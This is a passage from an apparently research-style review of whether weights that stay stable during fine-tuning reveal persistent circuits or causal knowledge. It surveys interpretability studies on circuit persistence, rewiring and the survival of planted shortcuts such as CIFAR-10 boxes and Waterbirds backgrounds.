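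Neither method ranks weights by stability. A weight that barely changes during fine-tuning has a movement score near zero, so it ranks below weights that grow in magnitude and above those that shrink. Movement pruning would delete almost all of these stable weights when it keeps 3% of the model, but could keep many of them when it keeps half.

### Attention heads that keep their role

Models that learned about brackets before they learned English provide the best evidence that part of a network can stay important when the task changes. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) call this first stage pre-pretraining in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Their most useful artificial language had 64 kinds of bracket. Every opening bracket needed a later closing bracket of the same kind, but pairs could cross, as in "([{])}". English has somewhat similar long-distance links, such as the one between a subject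 and its verb.

They trained a model with 160 million weights on these bracket strings for 500 steps and then on web text for 10,000 steps, about 665 million tokens. Its final loss on web text was 3.741, compared with 3.780 without the first stage and 3.754 when the first stage was 500 steps of other web text. Using random sequences of numbers as the first stage gave a loss of 3.798, worse than having no first stage. In a model with a billion weights, training on brackets first reduced the total tokens needed to reach the same loss by 33%. Strings that imitated only the short-range statistics of the bracket language helped less than the real strings, so the model probably benefited from learning something about matching brackets.

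Hu and colleagues then asked whether the model used the same parts for both languages. After the bracket stage, before the model had seen any English, they searched for the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. (Attention heads move information from one position in a text to another.) They saved this selection as a mask and trained the complete model on web text. They then mean-ablated every head outside the mask in the trained model.

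The chosen half of the heads predicted English better than the other half and better than random halves. It was also better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The difference from random masks had a p-value far below 0.001. The full network did better still, so the heads outside the mask had also become useful. Removing those other heads harmed judgements about the forms of words more than judgements about syntax and meaning, as one would expect if the chosen heads mainly tracked structure.

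The design is strong because the researchers fixed the subnetwork before the second stage began, so they could not have fitted it to the English results, and because they compared the effects of intervening on it, on its complement, and on random alternatives. It would also help to repeat the procedure after a first stage on random sequences, since heads that became influential in the first stage might have stayed influential whatever they had learned there.

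But Hu and colleagues selected the heads by pruning, not by stability, and left every weight in them trainable for 10,000 steps of AdamW. The weights probably changed a good deal, as they did in the similar experiments by Veitsman and colleagues. A head can apparently keep its role while its weights change, so a search for stable weights might have missed these heads. The experiment supports the idea that networks reuse parts across tasks, but not the further claim that the reused parts can be found by looking for stable weights.

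### Training only the circuit

If a small circuit carries out a task, training only that circuit might be enough to improve the model's performance on the task. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*. For each problem, they compared a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model and found the token at which the incorrect one went wrong. They then searched for attention heads and neurons that made the right token more likely when their outputs were doubled. Finally, they trained only those components for up to 50 gradient steps.

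They also ran the last step without the mask, so that any component could change, and compared both versions with LoRA, which they trained on a larger set of problems from the same benchmark. Accuracy before training is in per cent, and the other results are gains in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Circuit only | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
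| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The circuits made up only 1.59% of the components in Gemma 2 2B and 0.17% to 0.44% in the other models, yet changing them alone produced a sizeable gain. But the unrestricted version gained about as much, and most of the differences between the two are no larger than the variation between runs. The careful choice of training tokens seems to have mattered more than the choice of components.

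Restricting the update did not clearly protect other abilities either. On four tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, no model lost more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask. The mask did seem to help when Prakash and colleagues located the error in a solution with a cruder method. Gemma 2 9B then lost 4.0 points on trivia questions without the mask and 0.4 with it.

A circuit should also be compared with an equally small set of components from elsewhere in the model. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, made that comparison. They identified the attention heads that Llama 3.2 1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, on average 63 of its 512 heads. Mean-ablating these heads cut accuracy on Indonesian by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. They then fine-tuned the model on a few dozen examples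 in each of four related languages, changing only the circuit, only the random heads, or everything. Afterwards they tested it on the new languages, on Indonesian sentiment, and on recognising emotions and topics in Indonesian text:

| Part trained | New languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Circuit heads | 54.4 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
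| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| All weights | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Random heads outside the circuit learned the new languages almost as well as the circuit did and preserved Indonesian sentiment slightly better, but they lost more on emotions and improved less on topics. In a model with 3 billion weights, the circuit and the random heads tied on the new languages at 58.7%. The random heads again did worse on emotions (33.5% against 36.8%) but slightly better on topics (70.3% against 68.5%). The circuit therefore preserved other abilities better in some cases, but not consistently.

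These two kinds of training produce opposite patterns of stability. In one model the sentiment heads changed and most other heads stayed frozen, while in the other the sentiment heads stayed frozen, although they had mattered just as much to the original model. Both models learned the new languages about equally well. Nur'aini and colleagues say that a model can adapt either by editing a part it already uses or by recruiting other parts. For the proposal, this means that relevant weights may change or stay still depending on how the model adapts.

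Freezing weights also does not guarantee that the model will keep the abilities that depend on them. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning cut a model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.2% to 56.3%. Training about a tenth of the attention heads and freezing the rest of the network caused much less forgetting, which the paper attributes to the broad knowledge stored in the frozen feed-forward layers. But LoRA caused substantially more forgetting than this method, even though it freezes every original weight, because its added corrections changed what the model did with those weights.

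### How far to trust a circuit

Another test of the proposal would be to check whether the most stable weights fall inside known circuits. This test could only be as reliable as the circuits, and their reliability varies.

Searching for a subnetwork can create the function it is supposed to find, because choosing which of millions of weights to keep is itself a kind of training. It may produce a working subnetwork even in a network that has learned nothing. *Break It Down* therefore repeats its search on networks with random weights as a control. In one task, a network had to pick the odd one out of four images according to a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A mask for "inside" should do better on images that depend on that half of the rule, and deleting the masked weights should harm performance on those images most. In three of the cases tested, the pattern was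 not significantly different from that in random networks. One of the three was a mask for the number of shapes, for which the evidence from the trained network was already weak. All the other patterns were significantly different, so the method does find something real in most cases, but the control was needed to identify those cases.

Claims about stable weights need a similar control. Any threshold will label some weights stable, even in a network with random initial weights, which has no knowledge to preserve. If fine-tuning such a network leaves a similar pattern of stable weights, the pattern is evidence about the architecture and optimiser, not pretraining.

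Circuits also depend on the examples researchers use to find them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a popular family of circuit-finding methods 100 times on random resamples of the same data, for three simple language tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561. With this overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

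Part of the variation is in the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 by intervention, and found that its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. The faster approximations that researchers use in practice added enough noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

On the same measure, the unchanged weights in Mukherjee and colleagues' two runs with different seeds overlap by about 0.63. That is less impressive than the figure for circuits, because two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.46, while two random circuits would hardly overlap at all.

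A circuit can also fail to reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found by resampling gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average. Circuits that perform equally well can also be almost entirely different. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, on a task of completing a range of years with a later year, two settings of the same method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with an overlap of only 0.086. Both gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs. If stable weights matched one of these circuits but not the other, it would be hard to say whether they had passed the test.

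These results come from small models and one family of methods, and other tasks may have more stable circuits. The heads that Nur'aini and colleagues found did much better than random ones in every language the team tested. Still, agreement with a single published circuit would only weakly support the proposal.

### Deleting the most stable weights

A more direct test, which would not need a circuit, would be to rank the weights by how little they changed during fine-tuning, remove the most stable ones and see what the model can no longer do. None of the studies above does this. Panigrahi and colleagues compared the weights that changed most with learned and random masks, but did not include the weights that changed least. The other experiments choose components by pruning or by their effect on the output.

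Stable weights tend to be large, so deleting them could do more damage than deleting random weights simply because of their size. For the same Fisher information, deleting a weight of 0.1 raises the loss about a hundred times as much as deleting one of 0.01. The random weights should therefore match the stable ones in size, layer and type of matrix. A useful second version of the test would shuffle the values of the selected weights within each matrix instead of setting them to zero, because shuffling leaves their sizes unchanged as a group.

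The experiment should also use 32-bit weights, so that weights don't look stable just because small updates were rounded away. It should delete increasing shares of the weights, since others may compensate when only a few are removed, and the model should be tested on both its old abilities and the new task. If removing the stable weights did more damage than removing their matched partners, stability would help predict which weights matter, beyond what size and position already predict. If it did less damage, many of the stable weights would probably be dead.

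In the ice-cream regression, fine-tuning after the second kiosk opened doubled the weight on sunshine and left the weights on snow and wrappers unchanged. Deleting the snow weight would leave the loss at 0.25, so a deletion test would correctly identify that weight as dead. Deleting the wrapper weight would raise the loss to 1, compared with 0.75 for the sunshine weight. The test would show that the stable wrapper weight matters more to the model's predictions than the sunshine weight, even though sunshine is the true cause and wrappers are a shortcut.

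## How circuits fare when a model is fine-tuned

Whether a mechanism's weights change during fine-tuning does not determine whether the model still uses it. If a prediction depends on the product of two weights, fine-tuning can double one and halve the other without changing the prediction. Or suppose a thousand weights compute the effect of sunshine on ice-cream sales, and one further weight passes the result to the output. If fine-tuning changes only that last weight, from 1 to 0, the thousand weights stay the same but no longer affect the output. A search for stable weights would miss the working mechanism in the first case and select the unused one in the second.

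Researchers who compare circuits before and after fine-tuning mostly study what the parts of a model still do, and seldom report how far individual weights moved. Their results are good evidence on whether mechanisms persist, but we can only partly infer, from how they trained their models, whether that persistence would show up as stable weights.

### A wrapper over an old skill

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) examines whether fine-tuning removes a skill or only hides it. This is hard to settle in a large language model because nobody knows exactly which skills it has, so the paper uses small models with known skills. One model counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. It was built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The paper also uses small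 transformers trained on strings from an artificial grammar, which learned to count from examples, as a real language model would.

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count the letter "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data for the grammar-trained models, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. The researchers call this added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an otherwise intact skill. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were for "b", models tended to learn the wrapper. When the share was 10% or 30%, and some fine-tuning examples broke the pattern, the models learned to count "b" properly.

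Pruning provided the most direct evidence for wrappers. Jain and colleagues searched the fine-tuned models for neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of "a". In models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this old skill and damaged the new one. Removing so few neurons can hardly create an ability to count, so the ability must still have been there. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, gave further evidence. They could usually predict the number of "a"s about as well from a fine-tuned model as from the pretrained one, except in models that had rarely practised "b" and were fine-tuned at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate.

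Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. Models whose pretraining had included counting "b" recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, and the others within about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" from the start needed 4,500 steps to learn "a", and learned it only at the higher learning rate. Jain and colleagues take quick recovery as a sign that fine-tuning barely altered the skill, citing the work of Bengio and Le Priol on adaptation speed. That work supports this reading better than it supports using speed to find causes, because Le Priol and colleagues tied speed to the distance between the old parameters and the new solution. Quick recovery therefore suggests that the old solution is still close by, whether or not it is causal.

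The same thing happened in models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and after one version of this training 12% of the stories still had one. After 300 steps of retraining, the share rose to 81%. A model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also started at 12% and rose to 44% in the same number of steps. By 3,000 steps, both were at 81%.

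Wrappers partly fit the proposal, because a few neurons account for the new behaviour while the old skill remains. But Jain and colleagues did not check whether the weights behind the old skill had changed, and they deliberately used low learning rates, which keep all weights close to their starting values. When they fine-tuned the compiled model at the higher rate and removed the link between the two letters, its attention shifted away from "a". The old counter survived best when the new data let the model keep counting the wrong letter, so its survival did not show that it suited the new task.

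### What post-training leaves in place

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found similar evidence in full-sized language models. It examined entity tracking, the ability to keep track of things and their properties through a text. By patching activations from one model into another, it showed that the base model's circuit was still present in three fine-tuned versions and served the same function. Fine-tuning had also added components to the circuit, which improved performance. The paper studied only this task and leaves open whether circuits typically persist in this way.

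In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions that had supervised fine-tuning alone and versions that had complete post-training. To find where a model handles facts, they ran it on a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" and on a false one that named Seattle instead. They then patched activations from the true run into the false one, at one layer and one word at a time, and recorded how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Across seven datasets, the resulting maps for the base and the fully post-trained Llama had correlations of 0.98 or higher.

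Du and colleagues conclude that post-training does not change where a model stores factual knowledge. Their maps show where the information appears in the activations, by layer and by word, but not which weights supply it, so the weights could change without moving it. Du and colleagues also made the maps coarser by setting every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Any model that processes the sentence from left to right must process the city, then the country, and combine them before it answers. Some of the agreement between the maps may therefore come from the sentence itself, and a map from an unrelated model with the same number of layers would have been a useful control.

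Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-trained models can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, and have also developed new ones that the base model cannot use.

Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. The base model's direction worked almost as well in the post-trained models as their own directions did, and sometimes better. In the fully post-trained Llama, it classified 95.9% of statements about cities correctly, while that model's own direction classified 94.7% correctly. The direction for refusing harmful requests transferred poorly. Removing the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals of such requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only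 cut them to 95%. Post-training is meant to teach models to refuse, so we should expect a new mechanism for refusal.

None of these comparisons measured weight changes, but supervised fine-tuning changed most of the weights in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied. If the same is true of the models compared here, the truth direction persisted even though most weights changed.

### Circuits that change as a model learns

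Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that circuits had seemed durable because researchers had chosen tasks the models could already do. So they picked arithmetic problems that were hard for their models. Pythia-1.4B, for example, had 18.3% accuracy on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning and about 80% after.

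One study treated the model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections that carry one component's output to another as edges. At each of several checkpoints, it defined the circuit as the 5% of edges with the largest estimated effect on the output. Between checkpoints, the proportion of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the proportion of nodes that did. The changes became smaller as training went on. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Results were similar for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and for two larger models.

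Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model rewiring parts it already has. That may be right, but some of the difference between nodes and edges follows from the definitions. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a node with ten edges can lose nine of them and still count as unchanged. In addition, the original circuit reproduced the behaviour of a model that got most of the sums wrong before fine-tuning, so the survival of some of its parts would not show that a working method of arithmetic had survived.

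Most of these runs used LoRA, so the original weights were perfectly stable in models whose circuits had just been rewired.

Wang and colleagues also gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random. The changed edges were therefore a useful guide to where the new skill was developing, but finding them required a complete round of fine-tuning.

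Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, found an even larger turnover. Before and after full fine-tuning, they ranked Mistral 7B's weight matrices by their effect on the output, treating each attention head's matrices separately. The four tasks were completing a sentence such as "Aaron decided to give a drink to" with the other name mentioned earlier, choosing a pronoun, repeating a pattern, and filling in a missing name in a program's documentation. Only 9 to 12 of the 50 most important matrices before fine-tuning were still in the top 50 afterwards. When they ranked individual weights instead, 10 to 13 of the top 50 remained.

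The replacement is far from complete, since the rankings include more than 2,000 matrices and chance alone would give an overlap of about one. Some of the turnover is probably noise, because circuit-finding methods can disagree even about a single unchanged model. Comparing two models fine-tuned with different random seeds would have shown how much of it is noise.

The aim of *Beyond Static Interpretability* was to predict which components would matter later. Chen, Zhu and Wang first fine-tuned the model very lightly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, to find the direction $\Delta\theta$ in which the weights would start to move. They then estimated each component's future effect as

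$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

where $E$ is the component's estimated effect on the output, $S$ is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights move, and $K$ sets how far to extrapolate. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the projected end, then multiplies it by the distance travelled.

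This raised the overlap with the real top 50 matrices to between 28% and 36%, so the prediction still left out most of the later circuit. The prediction was useful for training, though. Updating only the 20% of weights that the formula ranked highest gave 98.8% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 55.8% when the weights were chosen by their importance before fine-tuning and 43.8% when they were chosen at random. Training all the weights gave 15.7%, which suggests that the shared training settings suited full fine-tuning badly, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

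Even for the components with the highest predicted effects, $E_{\text{before}}$ was at most a tenth of the formula's term for change. The components expected to matter most after fine-tuning were those whose importance responded most strongly to movement in the weights, so a list of weights that barely moved would be a poor way to find them.

### Which mechanisms persist

How much fine-tuning changes a circuit seems to depend mostly on how well the model could already do the task. Fine-tuning improved entity tracking by adding to a circuit that already worked, but on arithmetic it extensively rewired models that began with low accuracy. The extrapolation formula's useful range also depended on starting accuracy. For tasks with a starting accuracy near zero, the formula worked over a wide range of distances, with $K$ anywhere from 10 to 80. For tasks the model could already do fairly well,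 it worked best with $K$ below about 10, presumably because fine-tuning did not have to change the model much.

However, a circuit can change during fine-tuning even when the model already performs the task well. Mistral 7B started with relatively high accuracy on at least three of the four tasks where few of the top 50 matrices stayed the same. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found substantial circuit changes on tasks where starting accuracy was high, even 100%, although they report that prior mastery generally reduced the change.

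The disagreement with the work on entity tracking may be smaller than it looks, because the studies measure different things. Patching can show that an old circuit still works. A ranking shows which components have the largest effects, and new components can outrank old ones that still work. An old circuit could therefore remain intact in a model whose top 50 components are mostly new.

The kind of task matters too. *Navigating by Old Maps* followed circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B through supervised fine-tuning and separated attention from the feed-forward layers. Earlier research links attention to skills that relate one word to another, such as copying a pattern, and feed-forward layers to facts. To measure how far a circuit had changed, Chen, Chen and colleagues added up the changes in the effects of all its edges:

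$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{after}} - I_{ij}^{\text{before}} \right|$$

where $I_{ij}$ is the effect of the edge from component $i$ to component $j$. They then scaled the result to make different tasks comparable. One experiment trained a model to unlearn either hazardous facts about biology or the skill of copying a pattern from earlier in a text. In some runs all the weights could change, and in others only those of the circuit or of an equal number of random components:

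| Ability to unlearn | Components trained | Change in attention | Change in feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts | All | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Biology facts | Circuit | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Biology facts | Random | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Pattern copying | All | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Pattern copying | Circuit | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| Pattern copying | Random | 1.59 | 1.05 |

The circuit for facts changed less than the circuit for copying in every row, which agrees with what Du and colleagues found about factual knowledge. The gap between attention and feed-forward layers is harder to interpret. The distance is a sum over edges, so attention may score higher partly because a model has many more attention components than feed-forward ones. The distance would also rise if every edge strengthened equally, even if no part of the circuit had moved.

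The table's results for frozen weights are more damaging to the proposal. Freezing everything outside the circuit, or everything outside a random selection, left many more weights unchanged than ordinary fine-tuning does, yet the circuits changed more. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that freezing blocks components that fine-tuning would otherwise have brought into use, so the remaining ones have to change more.

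Circuits also changed more when the model had to learn a task while preserving a wide range of other abilities, and they changed even more when the circuits for those abilities shared components with the new task. These effects don't depend on whether the mechanism in question still holds in the world. The circuit for the same piece of knowledge could be stable in one round of fine-tuning and unstable in the next only because the developers had added a second objective.

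### Modules that stayed correlated

Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, come closest to the proposal, because they drew on the theory of independent mechanisms and made a claim about what survives fine-tuning. They built a system from several copies of LLaMA2-7B. Two copies were specialists, each meant to learn one kind of input. A third, the invariant module, processed every input and was meant to learn what all inputs had in common. A fourth copy, the router, represented each input as a vector and sent the input to the specialist whose typical inputs were closest. A final layer combined the outputs of the chosen specialist and the invariant module to predict the next token.

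Nothing so far would stop the invariant module and the specialists from learning the same things. Gendron and colleagues therefore added a penalty on their mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(H_I, H_S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{H_I, H_S} \,\|\, P_{H_I} \otimes P_{H_S}\right)$$

Here $H_I$ and $H_S$ are the final hidden states (the last internal activations) of the invariant module and a specialist. The formula compares their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent, and it equals zero only if they are independent. The penalty is needed because the invariant module takes part in every training step, so what one specialist learns affects the shared loss, which changes the invariant module and, through it, the other specialist.

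Gendron and colleagues fine-tuned the system on two sets of puzzles, each written in both ordinary English and symbols. In ACRE, the model is given a few examples and must work out which objects activate a device. In RAVEN, it must complete a sequence of figures. The penalty fell below 0.0001 during training, but the modules' hidden states remained correlated through most of the layers, and more strongly on test questions than in training. They concluded that language models rely on pretrained "partially domain-invariant mechanisms resilient to fine-tuning".

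If that were right, it would be close to what the proposal predicts, but the design made much of this outcome likely in advance. Gendron and colleagues trained the modules with LoRA, so the original weights could not change, whatever they encoded. All the modules also started as copies of one model, so the same text at first produced identical activations in each. The correlation at the end was what remained of this initial match after three passes through the training data.

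The penalty may also have constrained it only weakly. Its weight in the total loss was 0.01, and Gendron and colleagues had to estimate the penalty from batches of 16 examples. For two normally distributed quantities, a mutual information of 0.0001 would allow a correlation of only about 0.014. Clear correlations remained, so the estimate was probably measuring a different kind of dependence than the correlations were.

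Correlated activations are also weak evidence that the modules used a shared mechanism. The modules read the same text, so their activations could correlate because they both encode its length or wording, even if that information doesn't affect the answer. One test would have been to ablate the shared part and check whether both specialists lost the ability to solve puzzles. Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning, and with modules from separately pretrained models, would have shown how much of the correlation came from frozen weights and a common origin.

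If the invariant module had captured general mechanisms, we would expect it to do well on puzzles that differ from the training data. The results were mixed. These are the percentages of correct answers on the altered puzzles:

| Altered test | Version | One fine-tuned LLaMA2 | Whole system | Invariant module alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE, new combinations | English | 83.2 | 66.3 | 85.1 |
| ACRE, new combinations | Symbols | 88.1 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
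| ACRE, more activations | English | 91.1 | 63.4 | 92.1 |
| ACRE, more activations | Symbols | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.1 |
| RAVEN, four figures | English | 67.3 | 70.3 | 63.4 |
| RAVEN, four figures | Symbols | 74.3 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| RAVEN, nested figures | English | 67.3 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| RAVEN, nested figures | Symbols | 19.8 | 22.8 | 23.8 |

The whole system scored higher than the ordinary model on four of the eight tests and lower on the other four. The invariant module scored higher on four, lower on three and the same on one. Every score in the table is consistent with a test of 101 questions, so a lead of three percentage points would amount to three questions. Gendron and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once because of the cost, so they have no estimate of the variation between runs.

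A second experiment tests the claim of resilience more directly. Gendron and colleagues trained a system on ACRE and then on RAVEN. The invariant module's accuracy on the standard ACRE puzzles fell from 89.1% to 28.7% in the English version and from 92.1% to 39.6% in the symbolic version. Its mechanisms may have survived, as the counting skill did in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, but its performance was not resilient. The whole system's accuracy on the symbolic puzzles fell only from 95.0% to 90.1%. Gendron and colleagues explain that the router had stopped sending examples to the specialists trained on ACRE, so their weights received no updates. Those weights would have stayed the same whether or not they needed correction.

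After training on ACRE first, the whole system solved 83.3% of the English-language RAVEN puzzles with nested figures, compared with 51.5% without that training. Something it learned from ACRE apparently helped with RAVEN, though this may have been only the format of the questions.

It is also unclear whether the shared part had anything to do with causes. The router sent the English versions of the puzzles to one specialist and the symbolic versions to the other, so "domain-invariant" means common to two ways of writing the same puzzles. That includes the rules for solving them, but also the order of the examples and the form of the answer. Gendron and colleagues say they did not try to represent the tasks' true causal mechanisms, because these are unknown.

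## Whether what survives is causal knowledge or a shortcut

Suppose a search found weights that stayed stable because what they encode still holds. They would reveal causal structure only if fine-tuning tended to change the weights that encode shortcuts. The most direct way to check is to plant a shortcut in the pretraining data and see whether fine-tuning removes it.

### A planted shortcut

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats. They added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to many of the training images, in a position that depended on the class. The box is easier to learn than the shape of a cat, so the networks came to rely on it. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes.

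To compare networks before and after, they define a mechanism by what a network ignores. They treat the object and the box as separate variables in the process that generates an image, so they can intervene on either one. A network $f$ with weights $\theta$ is invariant to interventions on variable $i$ if they do not raise its loss on the dataset $D$:

$$L(f(D; \theta)) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\, L(f(D_{i \to \alpha}; \theta))$$

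where $D_{i \to \alpha}$ is the same dataset with variable $i$ set to $\alpha$. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. This definition concerns which features of the input matter to the predictions, so networks with very different weights can be similar.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks pretrained on images of which 60% had boxes, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In the last column, the box stays in place but a different photograph replaces the original, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the box. A network that ignored boxes would score about 10% there.

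| Fine-tuning | No box | Box in its usual place | Box moved at random | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| All weights, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all weights | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

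The ordinary fine-tuned networks seem to work well on clean images. But when an image contains a box, their predictions follow the box, even if the photograph shows something else. This is probably because the clean data contained no boxes, so the fine-tuning loss hardly depended on how the network would respond to one. Likewise, the wrapper weight in the ice-cream regression would keep its old value if training continued on data from a town with no wrappers.

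The learning rate affected how much the networks relied on the box. When 90% of the pretraining images had boxes, networks fine-tuned at the medium rate scored 49.6% with the box moved at random, compared with 15.3% at the small rate. In a separate experiment with 100 passes through the clean data, a large learning rate produced networks that clearly ignored the box. But large rates can also distort the useful features from pretraining, which leaves little point in pretraining. When every pretraining image had a box, however, even a small rate changed the mechanism, because the network had learned nothing about the objects that it could reuse.

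After fine-tuning at small and medium rates, Lubana and colleagues could also mix the old and new weights in any proportion, $(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + t\,\theta_{\text{after}}$, and the mixture still did well on images with boxes. They conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no such straight path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. Their remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning, therefore pushes the weights away from the old solution. It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. One raises the loss on boxed images at random points along the path, up to a set limit. The other pulls together the network's average internal representations of each class with and without boxes.

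The remedy worked well on CIFAR-10, as the last row of the table shows, but less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When boxes appeared in 90% of the CIFAR-100 pretraining images, the network still followed the box 46.0% of the time after the photograph was replaced. Lubana and colleagues did not measure which individual weights moved. Still, the low learning rates that keep weights near their old values also preserved the shortcut, and removing it required deliberately pushing the weights away from those values.

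### Causes and shortcuts in the same frozen weights

Retraining only the last layer did badly in these tests, although Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) had found it very effective in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95% of the birds in the training data appear on the matching background. A normally trained network did worst on birds on the wrong background, with 74.9% accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background.

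Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the network's last layer and trained the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations, keeping the other layers frozen. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to 92.9%. In recognising blond hair, where the shortcut was gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops using a background that is usually informative.

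The frozen layers must already have contained good information about the birds. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network whose training images never showed a bird on the wrong background scored 38.4% on the hardest combination of the normal test images, but 94% on the grey ones. Some of the information about birds may have come from earlier training on a large general collection of photographs. But they found similar results for networks without that training, on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture.

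Every weight below the last layer was perfectly stable, and together those weights encoded both the bird and the background. The last layer, which changed, determined which of the two the network used. Even a precise measure of stability could not have separated the cause from the shortcut here.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they used different fine-tuning data. The balanced Waterbirds data still contained land and water backgrounds, but these no longer predicted the type of bird, so a new last layer that relied on them would make mistakes, which training would correct. Lubana and colleagues' clean images contained no boxes, so nothing penalised a last layer for being sensitive to them. A test of whether a network has abandoned a shortcut therefore has to include the shortcut and make it misleading.

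Networks do not always learn the true feature alongside the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training, they could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network in which the true rule is whether two inputs differ, and a simpler feature correlates with the answer. It proves that the two features compete and that the shortcut dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data could improve accuracy on the hardest groups but left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

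*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that which layers encode shortcuts depends on the dataset and the architecture. So even if early layers are usually the most stable, they may still encode shortcuts.

### Why more data need not remove a shortcut

Researchers planted or chose these shortcuts in small datasets. Pretraining on a large part of the internet may not get rid of such shortcuts, however much data there is. The general argument for this applies whenever the input leaves out a cause that matters.

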